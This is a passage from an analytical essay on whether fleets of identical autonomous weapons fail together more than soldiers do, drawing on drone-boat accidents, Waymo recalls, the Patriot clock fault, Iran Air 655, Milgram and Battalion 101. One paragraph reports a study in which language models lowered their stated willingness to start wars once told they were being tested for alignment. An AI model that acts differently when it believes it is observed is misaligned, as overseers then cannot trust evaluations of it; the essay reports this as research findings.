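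A message to a single drone boat has already gone wrong in much this way. At a marina in California in June 2025, an operator on the dock accidentally released the safety lock that kept the boat out of autonomy mode, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, excerpted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026). The boat was still tied to a towboat, but in autonomy mode it had to keep 80 metres away from other objects. It sped off, swerved from side to side and capsized the towboat, throwing the captain into the water. It then turned back and advanced towards him, for reasons that remain unclear, until another captain put his own vessel between them. The captain in the water escaped serious injury. Engineers later added a physical button to the boats to block accidental commands.

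This harmful action came from a rule that would have been sensible on the open sea. Only one boat was involved because the operator sent the message to only one. If the message had gone to every boat in the line, each would have had the same rule, with a towboat much closer than 80 metres away.

### The boats that stopped in May 2025

A month earlier, the Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats when the boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, leaving them dead in the water. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown* quotes this account from a November 2025 Wall Street Journal report. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, which summarises the same report, says over a dozen idled. The boats relied on Lattice, Anduril's software for directing many machines at once.

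The boats stopped safely in the narrow sense that they neither ran off nor hit anything. But they became a potential hazard to other vessels in the exercise, and Navy personnel worked through the night to tow them in, finishing at nine the next morning. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. In a routine follow-up report, four sailors accused Anduril's representatives of misguiding the military. They wrote that unless someone immediately corrected and vetted the software configuration, there would be "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life".

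Anduril did not deny the failure. According to Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, the company said that several boats had to be towed to shore because of a software fault, which was fixed before testing resumed. It argued that large exercises bring together systems built on different assumptions and are the right place for such problems to surface. It called the reported failures a "tiny fraction" of its thousands of tests. In Semafor's *Anduril CEO incumbent defense contractors are fighting dirty*, its chief executive, Brian Schimpf, attributed the bad publicity to people who dislike seeing an industry disrupted.

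These accounts don't establish the exact cause. Anduril blames a software fault and the sailors blamed the configuration, so it could have been a defect in the program or a wrong setting that somebody had loaded onto every boat. Many boats evidently shared the same cause, because a dozen are very unlikely to have broken down separately during one launch. It's also unclear why the summaries give 30 boats in one place and over a dozen in the other. The fault may not have affected every copy of the software, or some boats may have run other software, since the Navy was testing programs from two suppliers that summer.

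In another Navy test off California, in July 2025, one drone boat stalled, and a second smashed into its side and vaulted over its deck while officials were trying to fix the software. Reuters obtained videos of the collision. A person with direct knowledge blamed both this accident and the capsizing in June on a mix of software failures and human error.

### Why most recorded failures are stoppages

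The documented cases are good evidence that many machines can fail at once, but much weaker evidence that they will all attack the wrong target. In each case, something else would have had to change for that to happen.

| Route | Recorded result | What would have made it a harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Design defect | Jets lost their navigation | A false position that looked plausible, used by a weapon to decide which side of the front it was on |
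| Faulty update | Computers crashed | A file that loaded normally and widened the range of targets |
| Shared service | Boats drifted | Weapons that went on attacking during the outage, when nobody could call them off |
| Enemy countermeasure | Shells missed | False satellite signals that steered them to a place of the enemy's choosing |

One reason for the pattern is that a fault can more easily stop a machine than make it attack the wrong target. A program that reads past the end of a list will often crash, as Falcon did. A drone that attacks the wrong lorry must still fly, detect, aim and fire correctly, so the fault must leave nearly everything else intact. Designers also make machines stop by default where they can, and the boats of May 2025 idled automatically when something went wrong. An aircraft cannot stop as safely, but its weapons can be designed to hold fire.

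A second reason is that armed fleets of this kind have hardly existed. The June accident happened during work on Replicator, a Pentagon programme to field thousands of drones. Manson writes that Replicator's creators were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed vessel. A clean record from unarmed boats is no evidence that armed ones would be safe. The Patriot batteries of 2003 were armed and automatic, and they shot down friendly aircraft, though one at a time.

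The most frightening version of premise 1 is still an extrapolation, but each change in the table is small, and spoofing is already in use.

Loss of function is also not always the lesser harm. If machines hold a stretch of the front and all stop at the same time, the soldiers behind them may be overrun. Programming machines to stop when their information is uncertain also gives the enemy a reason to create uncertainty, because jamming that would only impair a machine designed to keep operating would shut these down.

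### How much copies of one design differ

Differences in wear, sensors and surroundings may protect some copies from a shared flaw. StrategyPage's *Why F-22s Cannot Fly Into Tomorrow* (2007) reports that some pilots cleared the fault at the date line by restarting their systems while others could not, although the Honolulu Advertiser mentioned only failed attempts. Many AI models also draw their outputs at random from the probabilities they assign, so two copies may give different answers to exactly the same input.

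How far such differences help depends on how many copies still fail. Suppose the trigger reaches all copies together on a fraction *t* of occasions. Each copy then fails with probability *s*, independently of the others, and no copy fails at any other time. A copy's overall error rate is ts, and the chance that two given copies both fail is ts². Putting these into the formula for the error correlation gives

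ρ = (ts² − t²s²) / [ts(1 − ts)] = s(1 − t) / (1 − ts).

If the trigger is rare, *t* is close to zero and ρ nearly equals *s*. If nine in ten copies fail when the trigger arrives, the correlation is about 0.9. If differences in wear, sensors and random sampling keep nine in ten from failing, the correlation is still about 0.1, and the proportion of a thousand machines that fails varies as much as it would among ten independent ones. For a thousand copies to be equivalent to even five hundred independent ones, *s* would have to fall to about one in a thousand, and a flaw that made so few copies fail would hardly count as shared.

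The Excalibur figures suggest how large *s* can be in war. If jamming caused the whole decline, it defeated about nine in ten of the shells that would otherwise have hit. Random sampling would not necessarily lower *s* much. If a model puts 95% of its probability on the wrong answer, about 950 of every thousand copies will give that answer. Engineers can also turn sampling off, and may well want to for a weapon, because a program that always gives the same answer to the same input is easier to test.

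Location can do much more, because it helps determine which copies meet the trigger. Most F-22s were nowhere near the date line that day, and a jammer covers only part of a front. A commander can limit exposure by keeping some machines back or sending them by another route. But distance gives no protection when the trigger travels over the network that connects the fleet. Among computers that were switched on and running Falcon under Windows, one in Sydney was as exposed to CrowdStrike's file as one in London. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* notes that Linux and macOS systems, which do not use that file, were unaffected. An order to a thousand drones likewise reaches those in reserve as quickly as those over the front, unless someone has arranged for the reserve to receive it later.

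## What identical machines gain from shared tests and repairs

The network that can spread a faulty update to every drone can also spread the correction. Because the drones are identical, engineers can also learn about the whole fleet by testing one of them, whereas an army has to test and retrain its soldiers one at a time. These advantages could make machines reliable enough to outweigh the danger that they fail together. How much they help depends largely on whether the first failures are early and few enough for people to act on them.

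### What a test of one copy can prove

Suppose engineers put one copy through 3,000 independent trials and it never fails. If its true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, and a higher rate would make that even less likely. The engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. In general, after *n* trials without a failure, they can say with the same confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. Every other copy runs the same program, so the result holds for the whole fleet, apart from differences in wear and sensors.

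No army can certify soldiers this way. Getting the same assurance about each of a thousand soldiers would take three million trials, and a soldier would learn, tire or lose interest long before his 3,000th. The army could instead test 3,000 soldiers once each. If none failed, it could be fairly confident that the average error rate was below 0.1%, but the average could be that low even if one soldier in two thousand failed every time.

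The bound covers only the conditions in the trials. If a program always gives the same answer to the same input, 3,000 runs of one scenario count as one trial. The F-22 and CrowdStrike failures both came from conditions that testing had missed. In war, an enemy also looks for conditions that the engineers left out.

A clean record also does not show whether failures would coincide. Under the square rule, identical machines match the independent force only if they fail no more than about once in 9,000 operations, and establishing that would take about 27,000 clean trials, each as long as an operation. Engineers could perhaps run that many in simulation, but they would still have to think of the right triggers to simulate.

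### How many units fail before a repair

Suppose the thousand copies share a flaw that testing missed, and one unit a day meets the trigger. If engineers take three days to find the flaw and send out a repair, about three units fail and the rest are repaired in time. If all 1,000 meet the trigger at once, they all fail before a repair exists. Between these extremes, more units fail the longer the repair takes, just as more fail the longer it takes to halt a fleet.

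Those days include the time it takes someone to notice the fault. If a drone crashes on its own runway, people notice within minutes. If it hits a civilian lorry far behind the front and reports a destroyed launcher, nobody may suspect a fault for a month, in which case about 33 units fail instead of three.

Soldiers can also learn from one another's mistakes, but a warning rarely changes what everyone does. Suppose one soldier a day meets a situation that invites a certain mistake, and a warning on the third day stops nine soldiers in ten from making it. Over a 300-day deployment the soldiers make about 33 such mistakes, 30 of them after the warning, while identical machines that are all repaired on the third day make three. For flaws whose triggers arrive one at a time, this is probably the best argument for uniformity, and it gets stronger the longer the war lasts.

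Repair weakens the advantage of shared tests, though. A corrected program is a new program, so strictly speaking the old one's 3,000 clean trials are not evidence that it is reliable. Engineers can rerun the old trials automatically, which is much easier than re-examining a thousand soldiers, but in wartime they may feel they can't wait for the results.

### Waymo's recalls

In Phoenix on 11 December 2023, a tow truck was pulling a pickup that faced backwards and sat at an angle across two lanes. A driverless Waymo taxi wrongly predicted where the pickup would go and hit it. The tow truck kept driving, and a few minutes later a second Waymo taxi hit the same pickup. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the error to the tow truck and pickup facing different directions. Neither taxi had passengers, and no one was injured.

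Two Waymo cars misjudged the same pickup in the same way within minutes, which two human drivers would be unlikely to do. Nine days later Waymo began sending a correction to its cars, and by 12 January the whole fleet had it. Nobody could have retrained every driver in Phoenix in a month. But the correction came too late for the second car, which met the pickup so soon after the first.

Later repairs worked less well. In December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles because cars that had stopped for a school bus could start moving again while its lights were still flashing. (In the United States a recall may be only the formal notice of a software update.) All the affected vehicles already had the new software, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the federal road-safety regulator. In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether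 the update had failed. Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

Closed freeway lanes have been a more persistent problem. Waymo cars drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times in April 2026, five of them on one day. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the May events to software that put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. It estimates that all 3,871 recalled vehicles had the defect. Waymo restricted freeway driving on 19 May, and by 29 June every car capable of driving without a person had new software.

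On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into another construction zone, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Six days later the state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from all California freeways. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the department said the latest incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action over the May incidents. Waymo then stopped using freeways across the country. It also issued two more recalls, one over closed lanes and one over police hand signals. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, the whole driverless fleet. As of 20 November Waymo was still working on a fix for how its cars handle closed lanes.

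The cars in November may not have failed for the same reason as those in May. Still, a repair can reach every copy without removing the flaw if engineers misunderstood it or fixed it in only some of the situations that trigger it. The whole fleet then keeps the flaw while its owner believes it is gone.

The response to flooded roads was even faster. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty car encountered an impassable flooded stretch of road on 20 April, and Waymo made its first operational changes the same day. The resulting recall covered 3,791 vehicles, according to the regulator's letter of acknowledgement (NHTSA (2026)). But in May Waymo had to pause service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets.

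When machines are identical, it is also hard to withdraw only the faulty ones. Three Waymo cars entered the construction zone on 5 November, and the ban removed all the company's cars from California's freeways because any of them might have done the same. A taxi company can use surface streets for a few months. An army can remove a careless soldier from the line and leave the rest of his unit there, but if it grounded all its drones over one fault, it might have nothing to replace them with.

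Despite these failures, Waymo's own research finds that its cars have significantly fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers in the same cities. The company also reported no collisions or injuries in the closed freeway lanes. If autonomous weapons had a similar advantage over soldiers, assuming equal error rates would overstate how often the weapons err.

### The clock fault in the Patriot

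On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery defending the air base did not fire. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an inquiry by the audit office of the US Congress, traced the failure to how the system's computer handled time.

Once the radar had detected a possible Scud, the computer predicted where the missile would appear next and processed radar signals only from that area. The prediction depended on the missile's velocity and the time. The computer counted time in tenths of a second and lost a little precision whenever it converted the count into a number it could use in the calculation. The error grew the longer the system stayed on, and mattered more for fast targets.

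| Hours of continuous running | Clock error | Shift of the area searched |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.03 seconds | 55 metres |
| 20 | 0.07 seconds | 137 metres |
| 100 | 0.34 seconds | 687 metres |

After about 20 hours of continuous running, the incoming missile would be outside the area the radar searched. The army had designed the Patriot to defend against slower Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles, and to move after a few hours in one place. At Dhahran the battery had been running for more than 100 hours.

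The army had known about the fault for two weeks. Israeli crews ran data recorders on their Patriots, which American commanders had declined to do for fear that the recorders would shut the system down. On 11 February the Patriot project office in Alabama received Israeli data showing a loss of accuracy after eight hours. Because the machines were identical, a few recorders in Israel had exposed a fault in batteries hundreds of miles away. Engineers had corrected software ready by 16 February, but it took ten days to reach Dhahran, mostly because transport was hard to arrange in wartime, and arrived the day after the attack.

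The crew could have protected themselves without it by switching the system off and on, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. But the project office's warning of 21 February said only that "very long run times" could cause a shift, without specifying how many hours. Officials had assumed that nobody ran a battery long enough for the shift to matter. They had not used the Israeli figures to work out the limit, although the shift grew in proportion to running time. A 20% shift after eight hours becomes 50% after twenty, which is enough to lose the target.

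A modern army could send the correction over a network in minutes, provided the enemy wasn't jamming it. Faster delivery would have saved the 28 soldiers, but it would not have shortened the five days before the software was ready. Crews also had to shut a Patriot down for an hour or two to install each new version, which they did six times during the conflict.

Only one battery failed at Dhahran, although six protected the area's airfields and ports. The failure depended on how long a battery had been running, so batteries that crews had switched on at different hours would have lost their accuracy at different hours. If all six had started together and never restarted, they would have lost accuracy together. Staggered restarts would have taken very little effort and kept most of the batteries working at any moment.

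### Uniform conduct

Some wrongful violence is deliberate. Some soldiers kill prisoners or loot houses, and their commander may not know beforehand which ones will. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued that autonomous weapons could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, though not perfectly. A machine doesn't feel fear or anger, and it need not put its own survival first, so it can hold fire until it has confirmed that a target is hostile. It could also monitor the soldiers beside it and report their abuses.

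Uniformity strengthens his case. If 1% of a thousand soldiers are inclined to abuse prisoners, their commander has ten such soldiers, while a fleet of machines all running the same lawful program has none.

But if the program is wrong about the law, every copy makes the same mistake. If it counts anyone within reach of a rifle as a fighter, for example, every copy will shoot wounded men whose rifles have fallen beside them. Many soldiers given the same badly worded instruction would see that a man bleeding on the ground had stopped fighting.

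If there is a 1% chance that the program contains such a fault, the expected number of offending units is ten in either force. But if enemy soldiers learn that the drones kill everyone who surrenders to them, they will fight on when they would otherwise have given up, and more people on both sides will die. Ten murderous soldiers are less likely to have that effect, though they could still cause a scandal.

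A uniform fault should also be easier to find, because drones can keep video of every attack, while soldiers who kill prisoners tend to hide it. One correction would then fix every drone, provided the government wants them fixed. If it chose the behavior on purpose, it has nothing to repair, and the fleet will carry out the policy uniformly, whereas soldiers would vary in how they carried it out.

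### Whether the defence of uniform hiring applies to weapons

Scholars have debated a similar question about civilian algorithms. They call it monoculture when every decision of a certain kind depends on one algorithm, and polyculture when different decision-makers use different ones. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that monoculture is less harmful than its critics suppose. Their main example is hiring.

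The paper begins with farming, where growing a single crop species increases the risk of total crop failure, and warns against settling the question by a quick analogy. That warning seems right for hiring, since one firm's bad choice does not usually make the next firm's bad choice worse. It is less convincing for weapons, which can do more harm by failing together than by failing separately.

The best-known objection to monoculture in hiring is that an applicant rejected by one firm will be rejected by every other. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs is fixed. If ninety firms each hire one of a hundred candidates, ten remain jobless whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety. With one algorithm, the first firm's second choice gets the next job. The number of wrongful attacks is not fixed, so a drone that hits one bread lorry does not thereby spare the next. Hedden and Raghavan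 recognise this limit in their example of film awards, where every jury could choose the same actor, so a shared ranking would exclude more people.

The lack of a quota favours uniform weapons in one respect. Suppose five drones inspect the same lorry, and each has a 1% chance of mistaking it for a launcher. The chance that at least one drone attacks is 4.9% if their programs err independently, but only 1% if they run copies of one program and see the same thing. The copies make as many errors on average, but they make them together on the same lorry, which they can destroy only once. However, if the program misjudges a whole model of lorry, every drone endangers everybody who drives that model.

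Hedden and Raghavan also consider gaming, in which people raise their scores without becoming better candidates. A single algorithm gives everyone the same target, but they answer that polyculture may encourage gaming too, because a candidate needs to fool only one firm's algorithm to get a job. This answer fails in war because an enemy has to get past nearly every weapon that comes near him. He gains far less from fooling one design out of five than from fooling the only design.

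Hedden and Raghavan simulated 1,000 candidates applying to firms that could judge merit only roughly. They concede that firms with independent algorithms hired better people than firms that shared one equally accurate algorithm, but a single algorithm that averaged all the firms' estimates did best. An army could likewise combine several programs into one and install it in every drone. This might well improve average accuracy, but every copy would still share any remaining faults and any faulty update. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that such combinations are always practical.

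Their defence also relies on competition. A firm can profit by finding good candidates whom the shared algorithm overlooks, so a poor monoculture should attract rivals. In war, however, the enemy benefits from what the shared program overlooks.

The objection Hedden and Raghavan find perhaps most compelling is that monoculture explores too little. They model people who choose between two options, always taking the one with the better results so far. If everyone sees the same results, an unlucky early run can make them all abandon the better option. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, society is more likely to identify the better option if people form separate groups that don't see one another's results. Similarly, an army with a single targeting program can count that program's wrongful attacks, but it can't see how many another design would have made in the same places.

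Their point about detecting discrimination transfers to weapons more easily. Bias in hiring may be easier to find and remove under monoculture because the results depend directly on one algorithm's ranking, whereas under polyculture they depend on many rankings and the order in which firms hire. Similarly, an investigator who finds that drones have attacked ambulances in three provinces has only one program to examine if the fleet is uniform, but if the fleet runs five, he first has to establish which ones controlled those drones.

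## How independent soldiers' errors are

Premise 2 is that soldiers' errors, unlike those of identical machines, are largely independent. Studies of professional judgement support this for people who decide alone. But soldiers seldom decide alone, and in some of the worst cases nearly everyone in a control room or a battalion made the same error.

### People who judge the same case

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein recommend a noise audit to measure how much professionals differ. An organisation gives the same realistic case to employees who do interchangeable work and compares their answers. At one insurance company, the median difference between underwriters' prices for identical policies was 55%, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021). Claims adjusters differed by 43% on identical claims. The median guess among 828 senior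 executives had been a 10% difference.

Judges differ about as much. *Sentence Decisionmaking*, by Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, examined disparities in criminal sentences. About 200 judges considered the same 16 hypothetical cases and agreed unanimously on prison in only three, according to the University of Chicago podcast Big Brains. The average sentence was seven years, and according to Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years. Radiologists may be more like soldiers, since both look for something dangerous that can be hard to see. The share of breast cancers that individual radiologists miss when screening mammograms ranges from none to more than half.

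Some of this variation comes from lasting differences between people. For example, one judge consistently sentences bank robbers more harshly than another, or two underwriters weigh the same customer's history differently. The rest comes from changes within one person, as when a radiologist reads the same mammogram differently on another day. Copies of one program have almost none of the lasting differences, and their judgments vary mainly in the way one person's do from day to day.

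Variation of this kind doesn't prove that people's errors are independent, because a noise audit doesn't use the right answer. Kahneman told Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, that one need not know it to measure how much judgements vary. Errors also have a shared part, which he calls bias, and the two combine as

mean squared error = bias² + noise².

Suppose a hundred observers estimate the distance to a vehicle. Their estimates have a standard deviation of 200 metres, and they all use a map that makes the vehicle seem 100 metres too close. An audit would detect the scatter but miss the error from the map. If the scatter is independent, averaging the estimates reduces it to 20 metres, but the average is still 100 metres short. People who work separately can share a bias of this kind, and forecasters' errors are in fact correlated.

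Kahneman also regards noise as a defect. He defines it as unwanted variability in an organisation whose decisions are meant to be consistent, and an army is such an organisation. He is right about a single decision, because noise makes the average error larger, but when a thousand soldiers decide at once, the same noise keeps them from all making the same mistake.

Armies use drill, checklists and rules of engagement partly to make soldiers act alike. Common rules do make professionals more consistent with one another. Variation between American judges fell after sentencing guidelines became mandatory in the 1980s. Harsh judges still gave sentences almost three months longer than others, and that gap doubled after the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005. None of these studies tested soldiers deciding whether to fire, but soldiers who have trained together for years probably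 vary less in their judgments than underwriters do.

### How widely people and AI models spread their choices

The argument depends on soldiers varying more than copies do, and experiments with language models offer a rough comparison. In the clearest one, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2026) asked 301 people and 16 language models to name a city, a colour, a flower and nine other things. Some participants only had to give a valid answer. Others were told they would be rewarded for matching an unseen partner, or for differing from one. The researchers then calculated how often two independent participants gave the same answer.

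| What the participants had a reason to do | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% | 9% |

The copies agreed four times as often as people when nobody had a reason to agree, and did worse than people when they needed to differ. If jamming cuts two drones off from each other and each has to pick a valley to search, copies are more likely to pick the same one. Their written reasoning often included the point that an obscure answer would be best, but two copies that reason alike may settle on the same one. Making the models' output more random narrowed the gap with people but didn't close it.

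These figures show how alike copies are before anything goes wrong. They don't measure ρ, because naming Paris is not an error. They also come from models available in November 2025, and those that reasoned step by step before answering were better at giving different answers. An engineer could avoid the valley problem by assigning valleys by serial number, just as a sergeant could assign them before a patrol.

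War games are closer to the subject, though they measure spread less well. In *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), 214 national-security experts in 48 teams advised the president in a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all now old, simulated teams in the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o matched the experts this closely on nine or ten.

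The simulated teams differed from real ones mainly in how little their members' personalities affected the team's behavior. The researchers described every player on some teams as a strict pacifist and every player on others as an aggressive sociopath, and found no significant change in what the teams did. Real teams made up of such people would presumably have behaved differently from each other. The simulated players also rarely disagreed, and the researchers called their discussions a "farcical harmony".

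Some teams of experts in the game also seem to have been consistently more hawkish than others. Teams that acted aggressively on the first move also did so on the second 94% of the time, compared with 65% for teams that began by de-escalating. That gap of 29 points compares with 26 for GPT-4, 14 for GPT-4o and 13 for GPT-3.5. The margins of error are wide, so this is weak evidence that experts varied more than the models did.

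No replication of that game seems to have appeared. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) ran a related comparison in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*. They gave six newer models the briefings and options that American students had used in four crisis exercises. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement among the six models was 0.41, and adding the students' decisions lowered it only to 0.39. The models came from different companies, so the figure doesn't measure agreement among copies of a single model. The study also doesn't measure how much different groups of students would have disagreed in the same role, which premise 2 depends on.

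Other studies suggest that running one model many times is a poor substitute for asking many people. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) compared people's answers in four datasets with those of models standing in for them. The models used a narrower range of answers on 75% to 99% of the items, depending on the dataset. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), a model rated people's ability from short sentences. Its repeated ratings stayed close to one fixed judgement however much randomness the researchers allowed, whereas people differed in how they understood the sentences.

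However, copies of a model can vary quite a lot when they write free-form advice about a complicated crisis. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) found that all five models it tested gave substantially different advice when asked the same question again. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites other work in which rerunning a crisis simulation changed the decision. In the 2024 study, the models became more consistent when they had to respond to a specific incident, probably because fewer responses were reasonable. A weapon that can only fire or hold fire has even fewer options, so its copies may vary less.

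### What soldiers have in common

Soldiers share more before they decide than the people in most of these experiments do. They learn from the same manuals and read the same intelligence reports. They look through the same sights, and an enemy who has camouflaged a truck well has hidden it from all of them. Fear also affects many of them at once. If a car bomb kills two guards at a checkpoint in the morning, everyone on duty that afternoon will be quicker to shoot at a car that doesn't slow down.

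Soldiers also listen to one another. Sunstein told Big Brains that averaging several people's judgements reduces noise only if they are independent, and that early speakers can destroy this independence. If the first two people in a meeting confidently favour opening an office in Singapore, the third may keep her doubts to herself, and the fourth then faces three colleagues who seem to agree. The same people might reject the plan if the doubters spoke first.

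He compared this to an experiment with a music website. Visitors who could see which songs others in their group had downloaded tended to follow them, so a song could succeed in one group and fail in another. Choices became more similar within each group and more different between groups. If soldiers behave similarly, everyone in one platoon may make the same mistake while everyone in the next platoon, facing the same enemy, gets it right.

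### The downing of Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas. Seven minutes later the Vincennes shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

Captain Will Rogers and his crew had reasons to expect an attack. Bandar Abbas served both military and civilian aircraft, and intelligence reports had placed Iranian F-14 fighters there. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The gunboat battle was still going on, and the airliner's route led towards the ship.

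Kania (2018), in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, writes that the ship's Aegis radar and fire-control system misidentified the airliner and that the crew trusted the system too much. But the US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found from the ship's recordings that Aegis had tracked the aircraft correctly and that members of the crew had reported it wrongly.

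| | What the recordings showed | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A transponder code consistent with a civilian flight | A military code associated with F-14s |
| Height | Climbing steadily, to more than 12,000 feet | Descending, at about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 450 knots |

The mistake seems to have begun with one sailor, the petty officer responsible for identifying aircraft. He briefly saw a military code from a transponder, a device that answers radar signals, probably because he had left his equipment set to the area around the airport, where it picked up a military plane on the ground. He also checked a list of commercial flights and missed Flight 655, which had left 27 minutes late.

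Others in the control room then heard that the aircraft was an F-14. The large screens did not show whether it was climbing or descending, so an operator had to read successive heights from a small display and compare them. Once the men expected an attack, several came to believe that the aircraft was diving at them, although the recordings show no descent. The inquiry suggested that the officer who kept calling out the height and speed had unconsciously distorted the data to fit what he expected, which it called "scenario fulfillment".

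The airliner answered none of the American warnings, which seemed to confirm that it was a threat. Most of the warnings went out on a military distress frequency that it could not receive. The others, on the civilian distress frequency, did not identify it in a way its pilots would necessarily have recognised. One officer told Rogers that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers acknowledged him, but everything else Rogers was hearing suggested a fighter.

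Rogers received what sounded like several reports of an attack, but the men had all heard the same identification, so their reports weren't independent. The reports probably all depended on one man's reading.

Errors were strongly correlated within the ship but much less so beyond it. Commander David Carlson, on the nearby frigate USS Sides, also heard the aircraft described as an F-14 but judged that it was not a threat. He served in the same navy and knew about the same intelligence and the attack on the Stark, but he was not in the same control room and his ship was not fighting gunboats.

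A program that worked directly from the Aegis recordings might well have held fire, since they showed the correct height and speed. But if the petty officer had entered "F-14" into a network that controlled every ship's missiles, Carlson's separate judgement would have made no difference.

### Obedience and the situation

The control-room crew believed a false report, but soldiers can also go wrong together because someone in authority tells them to do something they know is harmful. The psychologist Stanley Milgram studied obedience to authority at Yale University in the early 1960s. He told volunteers that they were helping with research on learning, and an experimenter ordered them to give a man increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. The man was an actor and received no shocks. In the baseline experiment, 26 of 40 volunteers (65%) continued to the last switch, marked 450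 volts.

Milgram then changed the situation, and his *Obedience to Authority* (1974) gives the results.

| Situation | Volunteers who went to the end |
|---|---|
| Baseline, with the victim in another room | 65% |
| Victim in the same room | 40% |
| Volunteer has to hold the victim's hand on a metal plate | 30% |
| Experimenter gives his orders by telephone | about 20% |
| Two apparent fellow volunteers refuse to go on | 10% |
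| Someone else works the switches and the volunteer only assists | 93% |
| Two experimenters give contradictory orders | 0% |

The 65% alone is no evidence of correlation, because each volunteer in the baseline sat alone and could decide independently of the others. Correlation appears when everybody in a unit faces the same situation and the situation changes from day to day. If people decide separately once the situation is given, the error correlation is

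ρ = variance of the obedience rate / [average rate × (1 − average rate)].

Suppose a commander gives a criminal order in person half the time and by telephone the other half, and soldiers obey as often as Milgram's volunteers did. Then 65% obey in person and 20% by telephone, for an average of 42.5%, and ρ is about 0.21. By the formula for the effective number, if a thousand soldiers all receive the order in the same way, the share who obey varies as much as it would among about five independent soldiers. If the rate instead alternates between the 10% who obeyed after others refused and the 93% who obeyed when they only had to assist, ρ is about 0.7. These contrasts are deliberately sharp, and real situations would usually differ less.

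In *Behind the Shock Machine*, the psychologist Gina Perry found that Milgram's experimenter often went beyond his script to keep volunteers going and that many of them doubted the shocks were real. But when Jerry Burger repeated part of the baseline experiment in 2009, stopping at 150 volts for ethical reasons, 70% of his volunteers were ready to continue, compared with 82.5% of Milgram's at the same point. The exact rates may not apply to soldiers, who have trained to obey and can face punishment if they refuse.

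A shared instruction can also shift machines together, even machines from different makers. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models from 13 developers how willing they would be to start a war in 32 situations. When he added a sentence telling them they were being tested for alignment with human values, average willingness fell from about 21 to 7 on a scale of 100, and it fell in every model. The shift was toward peace, and he tested no people, but a sentence that a headquarters adds to every drone's instructions might shift a fleet just as uniformly toward aggression.

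### Reserve Police Battalion 101

Milgram's volunteers could believe that a scientist would not let anyone die, but the men of Reserve Police Battalion 101 had no such excuse. They were mostly middle-aged reservists from Hamburg. On 13 July 1942 their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, told nearly 500 of them to round up the Jews of the Polish village of Józefów, keep the men who could work, and shoot the women, children and old people. Unusually, he then said that any of the older men who did not feel up to the task could step out, and about a dozen did.

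The historian Christopher Browning reconstructed the day in *Ordinary Men* (1992) from 1960s interrogations of 210 former members. More men dropped out once the killing began. Some asked their sergeants for other work, and others hid or wasted time around the trucks. He estimates that 10% to 20% of those assigned to the firing squads refused or evaded shooting in these less conspicuous ways, and that at least 80% kept shooting until about 1,500 people were dead.

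This estimate of refusal is uncertain. The men were speaking to prosecutors twenty years later, so they had reason to exaggerate their reluctance, though some may also have kept quiet about refusals to protect comrades who had not refused. The massacre was also not an error from the commander's point of view, since he had ordered it. It bears on premise 2 because it shows how much individuals still differ when ordered to do something terrible. Some of the men refused, whereas copies of a program that accepted the order would all have obeyed. The refusals saved almost nobody, because the men who remained were enough to finish the killing.

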